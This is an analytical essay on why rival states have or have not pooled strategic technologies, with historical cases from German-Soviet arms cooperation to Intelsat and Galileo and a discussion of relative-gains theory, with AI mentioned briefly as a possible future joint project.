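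Germany and the Soviet Union were former enemies and ideological opponents in the 1920s, but it is doubtful that they were rivals in the sense that each was planning for war or a long contest with the other. If ideological struggle is enough to make them rivals, the strong form of the claim fails, because they pooled some of the most important weapons of the age. If rivalry requires planning for war or a long contest, the strong form survives, but only narrowly, because tanks and bombers can be used against anyone and each army was helping a likely future enemy. They did so because they cared more about their present enemies.

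Both were also outsiders, well behind the leading military powers. Each expected to catch up with France and Britain, which made the other's gains easier to accept. A country already ahead gains less from such a bargain and risks more.

### American electronics for Chinese fighters

In the 1980s the United States, which had more advanced technology, agreed to modernise a Chinese fighter, the F-8. American and Chinese troops had fought each other in Korea, and the two governments still disagreed about Taiwan, but both regarded the Soviet Union as the greater threat. They were already working together to track Soviet missile tests from listening posts in western China, which Chinese technicians had run with American equipment since about 1980.

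The fighter programme was called Peace Pearl. In 1986 the Reagan administration told Congress that it planned to sell China up to $550 million worth of electronics, and the following year the American company Grumman won a contract worth about $500 million to supply 50 sets of equipment and five spares. Each set included a radar, a navigation system, a computer and a display that let the pilot read flight data without looking down. China's F-8 was a fast interceptor with poor electronics. The new radar, from the same family as the American F-16's, would have helped it find Soviet bombers at night and in bad weather.

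The administration limited what China would learn by offering finished equipment without the designs or the know-how to manufacture it, so Peace Pearl was mostly a sale. The main element of pooling was fitting American electronics into a Chinese airframe, for which China sent two F-8s to the United States and engineers from both countries had to work together. The administration told Congress that the improved fighters would not upset the military balance with Taiwan, although some senators disagreed.

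President George H. W. Bush suspended military sales to China in June 1989, after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Some of the work on modernising China's F-8 fighters later resumed, but the price had risen, and China cancelled the programme in 1990 before receiving any modernised aircraft. By then the Soviet threat that had brought the two countries together was fading, and China soon began buying advanced fighters from Moscow. In 2001 a Chinese F-8 collided with an American spy plane near Hainan Island.

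Peace Pearl is a weak test of the strong form because the United States and China were former enemies who had set aside their quarrel, and $500 million of electronics for 50 aircraft could not have changed the military balance between them. Even so, the United States kept the manufacturing know-how, which would have been the most useful part to a future rival.

### Soviet help with China's atomic bomb

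The Soviet Union gave China much more valuable help in the 1950s, when the two were allies under a treaty signed in 1950. From 1955 Soviet specialists helped China look for uranium, build a research reactor and plan a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In October 1957 the Soviet government secretly promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just survived an attempt to remove him and wanted Mao Zedong's support in the communist movement.

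Soviet weapons scientists went to Beijing in 1958 and lectured on how a bomb worked, but the sample bomb never arrived. Khrushchev and Mao were quarrelling over military cooperation and how far to risk war with the United States. In June 1959 the Soviet government wrote that it would not send the bomb, citing its talks with Washington and London on a nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1960 it recalled its specialists, about 1,400 across all Chinese industries, and they took many of their plans with them.

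China finished the work alone and tested a bomb in October 1964. Its scientists had named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants, some of which Soviet engineers had helped design.

The atomic bomb was the only weapon in these three partnerships that both sides knew could decide the balance of power between them. The Soviet Union shared part of the technology with an ally and stopped as the ally became a rival. The German and American programmes show that governments will develop or improve weapons with a partner they distrust when both fear or hate someone else more. But neither programme involved two leading powers jointly making the weapons that their rivalry depended on.

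## Economic technologies: coal and steel, communications satellites and satellite navigation

Economic power depends on whole industries and networks, so rivals could share something strategic without involving weapons. Three agreements look like examples. France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority in 1951. The United States and its partners founded the satellite network Intelsat in 1964, and China joined Europe's Galileo navigation project in 2003.

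### The coal and steel treaty

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority that other countries could join. In his declaration, which Beers and Politics' *The birth of Europe* reproduces, he promised to change the future of regions that had long made munitions. Modern war needed huge amounts of steel, so neither country could easily rearm against the other if the same authority oversaw production in both. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined the talks, and the six governments signed a treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951.

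The treaty, published as CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), created a common market in coal and steel, without tariffs, import quotas or subsidies. The High Authority had nine members, no more than two from any country. They decided by majority vote and could not take instructions from governments. Their main powers were to:

- tax coal and steel output, normally at up to 1% of its value
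- lend to companies, and stop a company from raising outside money for a project that needed forbidden subsidies
- set maximum and minimum prices
- impose production quotas in a slump, if a council of national ministers agreed
- divide coal and steel among the countries in a serious shortage, if the ministers could not agree unanimously on how to do so

The power to ration steel was remarkable, because it meant that officials whom no government controlled might decide how much steel each country received.

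The treaty pooled markets and the regulation of production more than it pooled know-how. The High Authority never owned a mine or a steelworks, whereas the authority that American consultants proposed for atomic energy in 1946 would have owned mines and plants. The High Authority could collect information from companies but had to keep their trade secrets, including their production costs. The results of research it funded were open to everyone concerned in the six countries, but it could only make suggestions about patents and licences.

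Governments also gave up less control in practice than the treaty suggests. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked the ministers to declare a crisis so it could impose quotas, but they refused. Ministers did not agree to compulsory quotas for steel until 1980.

### Defeat, American pressure and the Soviet threat

West Germany had little independence to lose in 1950. The Allies still occupied it, limited its steel output to 11.1 million tonnes a year, and decided through a separate authority how much coal, coke and steel the Ruhr should export. The new treaty would replace these one-sided controls with rules that also bound France. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, accepted Schuman's idea at once.

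France wanted to act quickly because its steelworks depended on German coke and its officials doubted that the occupation controls would last. By sharing its own industry under a common authority, France could keep some influence over the Ruhr after the controls ended. Germany, its former enemy, was then too weak to demand much better terms.

The United States wanted a strong West German economy inside a united Western Europe. In 1949 its secretary of state, Dean Acheson, urged Schuman to take the lead on Germany. During the negotiations the American high commissioner in Germany, John McCloy, pushed Ruhr industrialists to accept the break-up of their largest companies and of their joint coal sales agency. The United States later lent the High Authority $100 million.

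The Soviet threat made German industry more valuable to the West. Five days after the treaty talks opened in June 1950, North Korea invaded the South, and by September the United States was asking its allies to let West Germany rearm. This raised the demand for steel and strengthened Adenauer's bargaining position. It also led France to propose a European army, so that German soldiers would not serve under a purely German command. The six governments signed a treaty to create one. France was already sharing coal and steel, the industries behind an army, with its former enemy, but its parliament rejected the shared army in August 1954.

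In the treaty's preamble the six governments promised to replace historic rivalries with "a fusion of their essential interests". France still saw Germany as a possible threat, and had signed an alliance with Britain in 1947 against a renewed German attack. But West Germany had no army and was not planning for war with France, so the two were former enemies rather than rivals. In 1951 coal and steel were expected to have high strategic value, and the French and West German governments seem unlikely to have accepted the High Authority without the occupation, American pressure and a common enemy.

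### Ownership and control of Intelsat

The United States shared communications satellites to compete with the Soviet Union. In April 1961, two days after a Soviet rocket put the first human into orbit, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win the space race. They recommended a global satellite system as well as a Moon landing. According to Forethought, American officials hoped the system would carry American television and influence to developing countries and help keep them from becoming communist.

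The armed forces were interested in satellites because they could reach remote places and might keep working after a nuclear attack had destroyed radio stations on the ground. Companies expected large profits from telephone calls. The American telephone company AT&T was already planning a network, but its satellites would have moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations to follow them. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which circle above the equator once a day and so appear to stay still. Poorer countries could use these with simpler equipment.

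In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a communications satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, a group of mostly allied European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Each member invested in the satellites and held votes according to its expected use of them, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because calls from the mainland to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico were included.

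This formula gave the United States just over 60% of the votes. Countries that joined later could receive no more than 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could never fall below half. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed support from members holding another 12.5% of the votes. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans on their own could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. Forethought notes that members made most decisions unanimously anyway.

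Comsat managed Intelsat's system and hired companies to design and build the satellites. It chose bids on price and quality, and American companies were far ahead. Hughes Aircraft built the first satellite, Early Bird, under a contract that Comsat had placed before the other countries signed. Early Bird went into orbit in April 1965 and could carry about 240 telephone calls or one television channel. Hughes and another American company, TRW, led the work on the next generations, with European companies as subcontractors. By 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent.

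Intelsat's members pooled know-how through free access to the inventions and technical data from its contracts, but the United States limited what else they could learn. From 1965, American policy was not to help other countries build satellites that would compete with Intelsat. When France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, NASA agreed to launch it in 1974 only if they used it for experiments and not for commercial traffic. Resentment of that condition strengthened the case for Ariane, the European rocket that first flew in 1979. The American armed forces also built a separate satellite system for their most sensitive messages, and American export controls kept military satellite technology from Intelsat.

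The Europeans had accepted American control because they could not yet build a rival network, and in return the United States had promised to renegotiate. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, phased out Comsat as manager and made it easier for groups of countries to set up regional systems.

Forethought, which wants a joint AI project modelled on Intelsat, describes Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. The history supports this, but Intelsat's founders were American allies or friendly neutral states, so it is not evidence about rivals. The United States shared the satellites partly because they had strategic value. It wanted other countries to depend on an American-led network before the Soviet Union could offer them one, and it achieved this by sharing the service widely while its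 own companies kept most of the expertise.

### Intersputnik, and the late entry of China and the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had little reason to join Intelsat. American and Soviet officials discussed satellite communications in Geneva in June 1964, but the Soviets showed no interest in membership. Votes based on international telephone traffic would have given them a tiny share in a system that an American company managed. Most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, and geostationary satellites serve the country's far north poorly because they sit very low in the sky there. The first Soviet communications satellite, Molniya 1, launched in April 1965 into an elongated orbit that kept it high over the northern hemisphere for hours at a time.

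The United States did not try hard to bring the Soviet Union into Intelsat either. It kept the negotiations away from the United Nations, partly because it feared that Soviet delegates would delay them. In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight other communist states founded their own organisation, Intersputnik, which gave each country one vote and stayed much smaller than Intelsat. The two superpowers never came close to sharing a network, so this was more a case of both preferring competing systems than of a failed attempt at pooling.

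The United States and the Soviet Union did share satellites for one purpose, which was to reduce the risk of an accidental war. In 1971, they agreed to move the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow, a safety technology like the locks on nuclear weapons, onto satellites. One circuit would use Intelsat and another the Molniya system. Each country installed equipment to work with the other's satellites, and the new link opened in 1978.

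China joined Intelsat in 1977. Before President Nixon's visit in 1972, American companies had agreed to supply ground station equipment that would let China use the satellites, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to such a sale because it could improve Chinese military communications. By 1977 ground stations were easy to buy, Canada and Indonesia had their own domestic satellite systems, and China was looking to the United States for support against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union joined only in 1991, the year it collapsed. By then fibre-optic cables were taking over telephone calls between continents.

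Both countries joined an established network as customers and minority shareholders. Telephone and television links were still useful to them, but the chance to gain early control of the world's only global satellite system, which had made the technology strategic in the 1960s, was gone. Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001.

### China's entry into Galileo

Satellite navigation had much greater military value in 2003 than communications satellites had when China joined Intelsat. A receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites, each carrying an atomic clock. The same signals can guide a delivery driver or a missile. The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), and anyone who depends on it has to trust that the United States will not degrade or deny the signal in a crisis.

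The European Union planned Galileo, a civilian system of 30 satellites, to free itself from that dependence. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) lists economic gains and technological leadership as the EU's other motives. Galileo would offer a free open signal to everyone and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), to users such as police, emergency services and armed forces.

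In September 2003 China agreed to take part in Galileo, and it signed on 30 October. It promised about €200 million towards a project that FlightGlobal valued at €3.5 billion. DW's *China Signs On As Galileo Investor* (2003) put the contribution at €230 million, but European officials consistently used the lower figure. According to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO*, Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner responsible, presented the deal as good for European business as well as for Galileo. A European system that Chinese companies had helped to develop would be easier to sell in China.

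The agreement, available as the Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003), covered a surprisingly wide field, including research, manufacturing, launches and ground stations. But it left several subjects to a separate agreement that the two sides never concluded:

- the PRS
- the system's security features
- the most critical controls of the satellites and ground network
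- classified information

China also had to seek permission before exporting certain sensitive Galileo items, and European export controls on dual-use technology still applied. On paper, the EU had limited which technology it would share.

In October 2004, China's National Remote Sensing Center, a state body, joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed Galileo's development. China set aside €70 million for the development phase, including a €5 million entrance fee, and €130 million for deploying the satellites. Most of the €70 million was to pay for work in China. The centre assigned this work to China Galileo Industries, a company owned by large state aerospace and electronics groups.

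The first three contracts, signed in July 2005, were modest. Agence Europe's *Three contracts signed with China* (2005) reports that they covered fishing, commercial positioning services and the ionosphere, the part of the upper atmosphere that distorts satellite signals. According to the Taipei Times (2005), Chinese companies would also develop a land transport system that the EU hoped might become a worldwide standard. Times Higher Education's *China and Europe* notes that officials then planned seven projects, some of them on satellites and ground equipment. But none of the first three contracts let Chinese engineers help design the core of the system.

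### How the partnership failed

The United States had opposed parts of Galileo before China joined. Europe had planned to place Galileo's PRS signal on some of the same frequencies as M-code, the new American military signal. American forces would then have been unable to jam Galileo on a battlefield without also jamming their own signal. In 2004 the Europeans agreed to move the PRS. SpaceNews observed that they had implicitly accepted that the United States could jam Galileo and keep using GPS.

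China's membership also worried Washington, since Chinese missiles might use an accurate signal that the United States did not control. European governments were also considering lifting the arms embargo they had imposed on China after the killings of 1989. Members of the US Congress threatened to restrict Europe's access to defence technology if they did, and the EU shelved the idea in 2005. This pressure made European officials more careful about what they gave China, but it was probably not the only reason they excluded China from the PRS. European governments would not readily have shared an encrypted signal that their own forces might use in war, and the 2003 agreement had already excluded that signal.

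The exclusion made China's investment much less worthwhile. Galileo's open signal would be free, so China did not need to pay €200 million to use it. Membership could offer know-how, a say in running the system and perhaps, eventually, the secure signal. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* describes how China was shut out of Galileo's governing bodies after paying to join. The EU closed the Joint Undertaking at the end of 2006 and transferred its work to an EU agency in which China had no seat.

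By then China had its own navigation system, BeiDou. Its first satellites, launched from 2000, covered only China and nearby areas, and users had to send a signal to get their position. In 2006 China announced a much larger version, then known abroad as Compass, that would work like GPS. Many Europeans could not tell whether China was serious. *Compass Chinese satnav or Galileo bluff* (2006) suggested that China might be using the plan to bargain for a larger role in Galileo. China had ordered 18 to 20 atomic clocks, too few for a global system, which would need at least 21 satellites.

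China also planned to put its new military signal on frequencies that overlapped with the PRS, the same tactic Europe had tried on the United States. SpaceNews reported speculation among European officials that China wanted to use the overlap to bargain for access to the PRS. Europe was in a weak position to resist because, as Dinerman pointed out in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, it had no alliance with China through which to apply pressure and little commercial leverage.

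China followed through on its plan for a larger BeiDou. It launched the first of the new satellites in April 2007, offered a regional service from December 2012 and completed a global system in 2020. Galileo began its first services only in December 2016. After talks with private investors collapsed, the EU decided in 2007 to pay for Galileo's deployment from public funds, and China never became a partner in that phase. Even if China spent the whole €70 million for development, it contributed only about a third of what it had promised.

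Strategic distrust was only part of what went wrong. The European Court of Auditors found that closing the Joint Undertaking also damaged relations with Israel's representative, because officials had trouble transferring the Chinese and Israeli agreements to the new agency. Galileo was late, over budget and badly managed, and any outside partner might have been disappointed. But poor management does not explain why Europe kept the secure signal to itself or why China wanted a military system that no other government could control.

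Galileo comes closer than coal and steel or Intelsat to a joint economic project between strategic opponents. Most EU members were allies of the United States, which was planning for a war with China, though the EU was not preparing for one. The partners shared applications and scientific studies, the parts with the least strategic value, and fell out over control of the system and access to its secure signal. Keeping the sensitive parts separate made the agreement possible, but China then gained too little from the project to stay in it.

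### What companies passed to China

BeiDou still benefited from European technology. The clocks China had ordered came from Temex Neuchâtel Time, a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe* describes how engineers at a Belgian company tested the new Chinese signals on their receivers, and treats BeiDou as part of China's worldwide search for military know-how. China could buy from companies some of what it had failed to get by partnering with governments.

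Companies also passed on technology through joint ventures, which a foreign company and a local partner own together. Volkswagen agreed in 1984 to set one up with a Shanghai carmaker. China later required most foreign car companies to work this way, with a local partner holding at least half, and did not fully lift the rule for passenger cars until 2022. The foreign companies trained workers, improved local suppliers and showed Chinese managers how to run a modern factory. Such know-how is tacit knowledge, the kind that the American and Chinese weapons laboratories had found hardest to exchange safely.

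Some of the technology was close to military use. McDonnell Douglas, an American aircraft company, assembled airliners with a partner in Shanghai from the 1980s. In 1994 it sold China machine tools from a factory in Ohio for the airliner programme, and some of them ended up at a plant that made missiles. General Electric formed an equal partnership with a Chinese state aerospace group in 2011 to make electronics for airliners. In 2016 the American company AMD licensed the design of its newest processors to a Chinese joint venture for $293 million.

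Deals like these are a serious objection to the idea that rivals keep their most valuable technologies to themselves. For decades, companies probably transferred far more of the West's useful know-how to China than all intergovernmental projects combined. States were involved on both sides, since American and European governments knew about the trade and mostly welcomed it, and the Chinese state owned many of the local partners.

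Even so, a company faces a different choice from a government. Volkswagen could weigh the profits from Chinese sales against the risk of training a competitor. But if its partner became stronger, much of the harm would fall on other German companies and their workers, and a foreign carmaker had no reason to consider the effect on military power. These effects on others are the externality in Ding and Dafoe's definition of a strategic asset. A government that worries about relative gains has to consider them, which is one reason it may forbid a deal that its own companies want.

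The companies wanted customers and cheap production, while Chinese officials wanted technology. The two sides had no joint plan to develop a strategic industry. Foreign companies often brought older products and kept their newest research at home. The Santana saloon, which Volkswagen introduced in Shanghai in the 1980s, stayed in production in China until 2012. AMD's processors were an exception, but its deal did not last long once the American government treated it as a security issue.

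The United States and China dispute how far the Chinese state forced these transfers. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest. In 2018 the American trade representative concluded that Chinese officials still used ownership rules and licences to press companies to do so. China replied that the companies had signed their contracts freely. Both accounts can be true, because a company may willingly accept a condition it dislikes to enter a market that large.

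American policy also changed with the rivalry. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export restrictions against communist countries through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could block a sensitive sale. They closed it in 1994, and the looser arrangement that followed let each country decide for itself. American officials in the 1990s and 2000s generally expected trade to make China richer and friendlier, and many did not see it as the kind of rival the Soviet Union had been.

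Congress strengthened export controls in 2018, the year after the American government officially named China a strategic competitor. Lawmakers first considered reviewing American joint ventures abroad, but companies objected, and Congress widened controls on the technology instead. In June 2019 the government put AMD's Chinese partners on a trade blacklist, which stopped AMD from giving them further help. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans without a licence from helping to make advanced chips in China. Since January 2025 it has also banned some American investments in Chinese AI, quantum technology and chips.

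These rules turned many commercial decisions into government ones. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Like the 1980s sale of electronics for Chinese fighters, this was a sale of finished products rather than of the skill to make them.

Technology now also flows from China to the United States. In 2023 Ford announced that it would build and own a battery factory in Michigan, using technology licensed from CATL, the Chinese company that leads the industry. Members of Congress objected to depending on a Chinese supplier. In July 2025 China added some methods of making battery materials to its own list of restricted exports, so Chinese companies now need permission to share them abroad.

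## What the cases have in common and what explains them

None of the eight cases involved two clear rivals jointly developing something that either expected to change the balance between them. The table lists the main agreements and offers by date.

| Agreement or offer | Rivals? | Expected strategic value | Depth of pooling | Separability | Shared enemy or danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
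| German and Soviet bases, from 1924 | Doubtful | High | Joint testing, some joint design | Low | Poland and the Versailles powers | Closed in 1933; war in 1941 |
| Atomic authority, 1946 | Yes | Very high | Joint design and operation (proposed) | Low | Nuclear war | No agreement |
| Coal and steel, 1951 | Former enemies | High | Shared regulation, little know-how | Medium | Soviet Union | Ran its full 50 years |
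| Soviet help with China's bomb, 1957 | Allies | Very high | Transfer of know-how | Low | United States | Stopped in 1959–60 |
| Nuclear locks, 1962 | Yes | Low | Principle disclosed | High | Unauthorised launch | Soviet locks; American influence unclear |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Mostly allies | High | Joint system, mainly American design | High | Soviet Union | Global network |
| CERN and Serpukhov, 1967 | Yes | Low | Joint design of one instrument | High | None | New physics |
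| Apollo-Soyuz, 1972 | Yes | Low | Joint design of docking system | High | None | One flight, no successor |
| Fusion reactor, 1986 | Yes | Uncertain: large but distant gains | Joint design | High | None | Led to ITER |
| Missile defence, 1986 | Yes | Very high | Unclear (proposed) | Low | Nuclear war | Refused |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1987 | Yes | Low | Joint experiment | High | Nuclear war | Treaty approved in 1990 |
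| Space station, 1993 | Doubtful | Low | Separate parts | High | Spread of missile skills | Still in orbit |
| American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994 | Doubtful | Low | Exchange of methods | Medium | Theft of nuclear material | Ended in 1999 |
| Galileo, 2003 | Doubtful | High | Applications only | High | None | China left out of the finished system |

All the entries for strategic value and separability are judgements, as are those marked "doubtful". Another reader might call Germany and the Soviet Union rivals in the 1920s. The entries for depth and outcome come from the historical record, though the short labels leave out much of the detail.

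Partners who pooled the core of a high-value technology always had a common enemy. Those who shared only a danger, such as nuclear war or theft, limited their cooperation to safety and measurement.

### Relative gains

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco made the best-known case that fear of a partner's gains prevents cooperation. He was answering liberal institutionalists, who held that governments mainly fear being cheated and that international institutions can reduce this fear. Grieco argued that even an honest partner can be dangerous, because no world government protects states from each other. Each state therefore has to ask whether a partner that gains more could later turn that advantage into military or bargaining power.

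Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, gives Grieco's formula for the value of a deal to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k, which is greater than zero, measures how much the state fears a gap between them. The state accepts if U is positive, which is the same as saying

V > W × k/(1 + k)

A state therefore accepts a deal if its own gain exceeds a certain fraction of its rival's gain, and this fraction rises towards one as fear grows.

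Suppose a joint project would be worth 10 to country A and 15 to country B. If A's k is 1, A needs more than half of B's gain, or 7.5, so it accepts. If A's k is 4, it needs more than four-fifths, or 12, so it refuses, although the project would make it better off. B could still win A's agreement by giving A 2 of its 15. A would then gain 12 and need only more than 10.4, which is four-fifths of B's remaining 13.

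Under this formula, even a very fearful state accepts an equal deal. This helps explain why rivals have matched their contributions so carefully. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, each sent seven scientists to the other's accelerator, and their 1975 docking mechanism was symmetrical. But the formula does not explain why rivals pool only technologies of low strategic value, since they could in principle share a new weapon equally.

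Rival states probably don't pool weapons technology because a weapon is worth little to a country whose only likely enemy has the same one. V is then close to zero for both, so there is no profit to divide. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes the related argument that when two states divide anything important enough to fight over, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other, and any goodwill that follows is a separate benefit.

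A third country can make a deal worth accepting. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter much less once a state has more than one other country to worry about, because both partners in a deal also gain on everyone outside it. Suppose A fears country C as much as it fears B, and C has no part in the project. A now compares its gain of 10 with the average of B's 15 and C's zero, which is 7.5. Its own gain is larger, so it accepts even if k is 4. Germany and the Soviet Union were in roughly this position in the 1920s, since both were trying to catch up with France and Britain. The United States and the Soviet Union had no third power of their own size to gain on during most of the Cold War.

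Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, predicted that security fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He thought that with several major powers and shifting alliances, a state could seldom make itself safer by cutting economic ties. His prediction fit American policy towards China for about twenty years, but not the export controls that began in 2018. The later controls on chipmaking machines did run into a difficulty of the kind he described, because Dutch and Japanese companies also made the machines and Washington had to persuade other governments to join in.

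Another reply to Grieco, Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), traced the fear of a rival's gains to the constraints that states face, not to their preferences. In Powell's model, states care only about how well off they end up. When fighting would do them little harm, a rival that gets ahead now may attack and take later gains, so an unequal deal is risky. When fighting would do them great harm, the rival can do less with its lead, and the same two states can cooperate. The size of k therefore needs explaining.

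Powell's version fits the nuclear cases. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb with which to retaliate, so a war would have harmed the United States much less than it would have later. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A working missile shield would have made attacking less dangerous again for whoever had it, so letting a rival lead in missile defence was especially dangerous.

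Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons to fear a rival's gains.

All three versions are hard to apply because nobody can observe k. An analyst who infers strong fear from every refusal can explain any case afterwards but can't predict whether states will cooperate. War plans are better evidence of k than refusals are. American planners had drafted plans for an atomic war against the Soviet Union before the 1946 negotiations began, whereas the German army of the 1920s was planning to fight Poland and France. These plans suggest that k was high in the 1946 negotiations, which failed, and lower in the German case, which produced tanks.

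### Separability and the exposure of secrets

Bucknall and colleagues list two separate risks of joint projects. A rival may gain more than its partner from the results, and the work may expose sensitive information about some other technology. Even a project that benefits both sides equally can therefore let one of them learn too much about the other.

The most systematic study of this second risk, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is about arms control. Vaynman and Volpe point out that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others. They therefore examine two properties that vary from one technology to another.

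Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, while many military drones look just like commercial ones. Distinguishability also depends on whether the military and civilian versions come from the same production lines, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to look more closely to catch a violation.

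Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who visit a shipyard to check a limit on battleships may also learn about other warships and commercial shipbuilding. High integration therefore makes inspections riskier for the country that allows them.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these two measures to 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in the modern era.

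| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the last group a "dead zone" because an agreement would need close inspection that neither side could safely allow. AI probably belongs there too, since armies and ordinary businesses can use the same models.

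Unlike parties to an arms control treaty, the partners in a space station have not promised to give anything up, so they do not have to catch each other cheating. This may be why the United States and the Soviet Union could dock two spacecraft but never agreed to limit anti-satellite weapons. But joint design exposes more than inspection does, because engineers have to explain their work to each other.

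The cases in the table fit this account fairly well. Nuclear locks and space station modules were easy to separate from the secrets around them, but a jointly controlled missile shield was not.

The atomic authority proposed in 1946 fits this explanation less well. Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as narrow, and many countries later accepted intrusive inspection of their nuclear plants. The Soviet Union refused when its territory was still largely closed to foreigners and inspectors could have identified bombing targets. Spy satellites photographed many of those sites in the 1960s. How much an inspection reveals depends on what the other side already knows as well as on the technology.

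Separability also has a drawback for the partner that wants to learn. The parts of Galileo that Europe could safely share were not worth €200 million to China. Sharing requires parts that one side can safely give and the other still wants, and a valuable technology may have very few of them.

### Cost and distant payoff

Perhaps rivals share fusion research and space stations simply because both are expensive and slow to produce benefits. Cost led the United States to leave ITER for several years and nearly ended the American space station project before Russia joined.

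A distant payoff should also reduce the fear that a rival will gain more. Governments care less about gains that are decades away, and nobody knows which country's industry will be best placed to use them. In Grieco's terms, V and W are both small, and neither side can tell which will be larger.

But rivals have not shared the most expensive weapons, as they would have if cost alone explained sharing. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on missile defence, and the war-damaged Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb. Governments find the money for technologies they think decisive. High cost gives a government a reason to look for partners, and strategic value affects which partners it will consider.

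High costs do not always lead rivals to cooperate, even in harmless fields. Physicists proposed a world accelerator in the 1970s because such machines were becoming so large, yet each bloc went on building its own.

### Projects that serve diplomacy

Leaders have sometimes wanted a joint project more than the technology it would produce, as with the 1985 fusion statement and the Apollo-Soyuz docking. On this account, rivals choose technologies of low strategic value because they want to make a visible gesture without giving up much.

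Symbolism explains why governments also refuse to share harmless things, which relative gains and separability do not. If joining a project signals friendship, a government can protest by leaving it. Reagan let the space agreement lapse over Poland, and CERN ended its cooperation with Russia over Ukraine. Concern about what the other side might learn had little to do with either decision.

Prestige can also work against pooling, because a country seeking prestige usually wants the achievement to be its own. Hatz cites a study by Barnhart that emphasises prestige as a cause of the space race.

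Symbolism has two weaknesses as a general explanation. It better explains why projects begin than why they last, since ITER and the space station both outlived the friendlier relations that produced them. It also does not explain secret cooperation, such as the German and Soviet bases.

### High and low politics

Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, drew a broader distinction in the 1960s to explain why European integration had stalled. Low politics covered matters such as trade and farming, where governments could make up for a loss in one deal with a gain in the next. In high politics, which meant defence, foreign policy and a nation's standing in the world, a single mistake might be irreparable, and governments preferred to control the risks themselves rather than share them.

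Functionalists had been more hopeful. In the 1940s, David Mitrany proposed that countries start by handing practical tasks to international bodies of experts, expecting the habit of cooperation to spread. Ernst Haas, who studied the coal and steel community in the 1950s, described how integration in one industry created pressure for more in the next. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* cites his later view that Western European countries were arguing less over how to divide the gains than over how to increase them.

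Europe's history partly supports both sides. The six coal and steel countries agreed in 1957 to create a wider common market, as Haas would have expected. But the French parliament had already rejected a proposed European army in 1954, and the EU still has none.

Cooperation among rivals has hardly spread. Apollo-Soyuz did not lead to a joint station in the Soviet period, CERN's work at Serpukhov did not lead to a shared accelerator, and ITER's members are planning their power stations separately. The joint work of the American and Russian weapons laboratories comes closest to an exception, though the end of the Cold War may explain its growth better than the habit of cooperating does.

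Hoffmann's distinction between high and low politics describes the pattern without quite explaining it. Coal and steel had been war industries, yet six governments put them under common regulation. If a subject counts as high politics only when governments refuse to share it, the theory is circular, just as it is circular to define a technology as strategic because states refuse to share it.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

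The most useful comparison is between cases involving the same two governments. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on missile defence while their aides made progress on fusion. Fourteen months later their governments agreed to measure each other's nuclear tests. General hostility, the danger of nuclear war and the number of great powers were much the same throughout, so the different outcomes must be due mainly to the technologies. The distinction between high and low politics cannot explain these outcomes, because measuring nuclear explosions is very closely tied to national defence.

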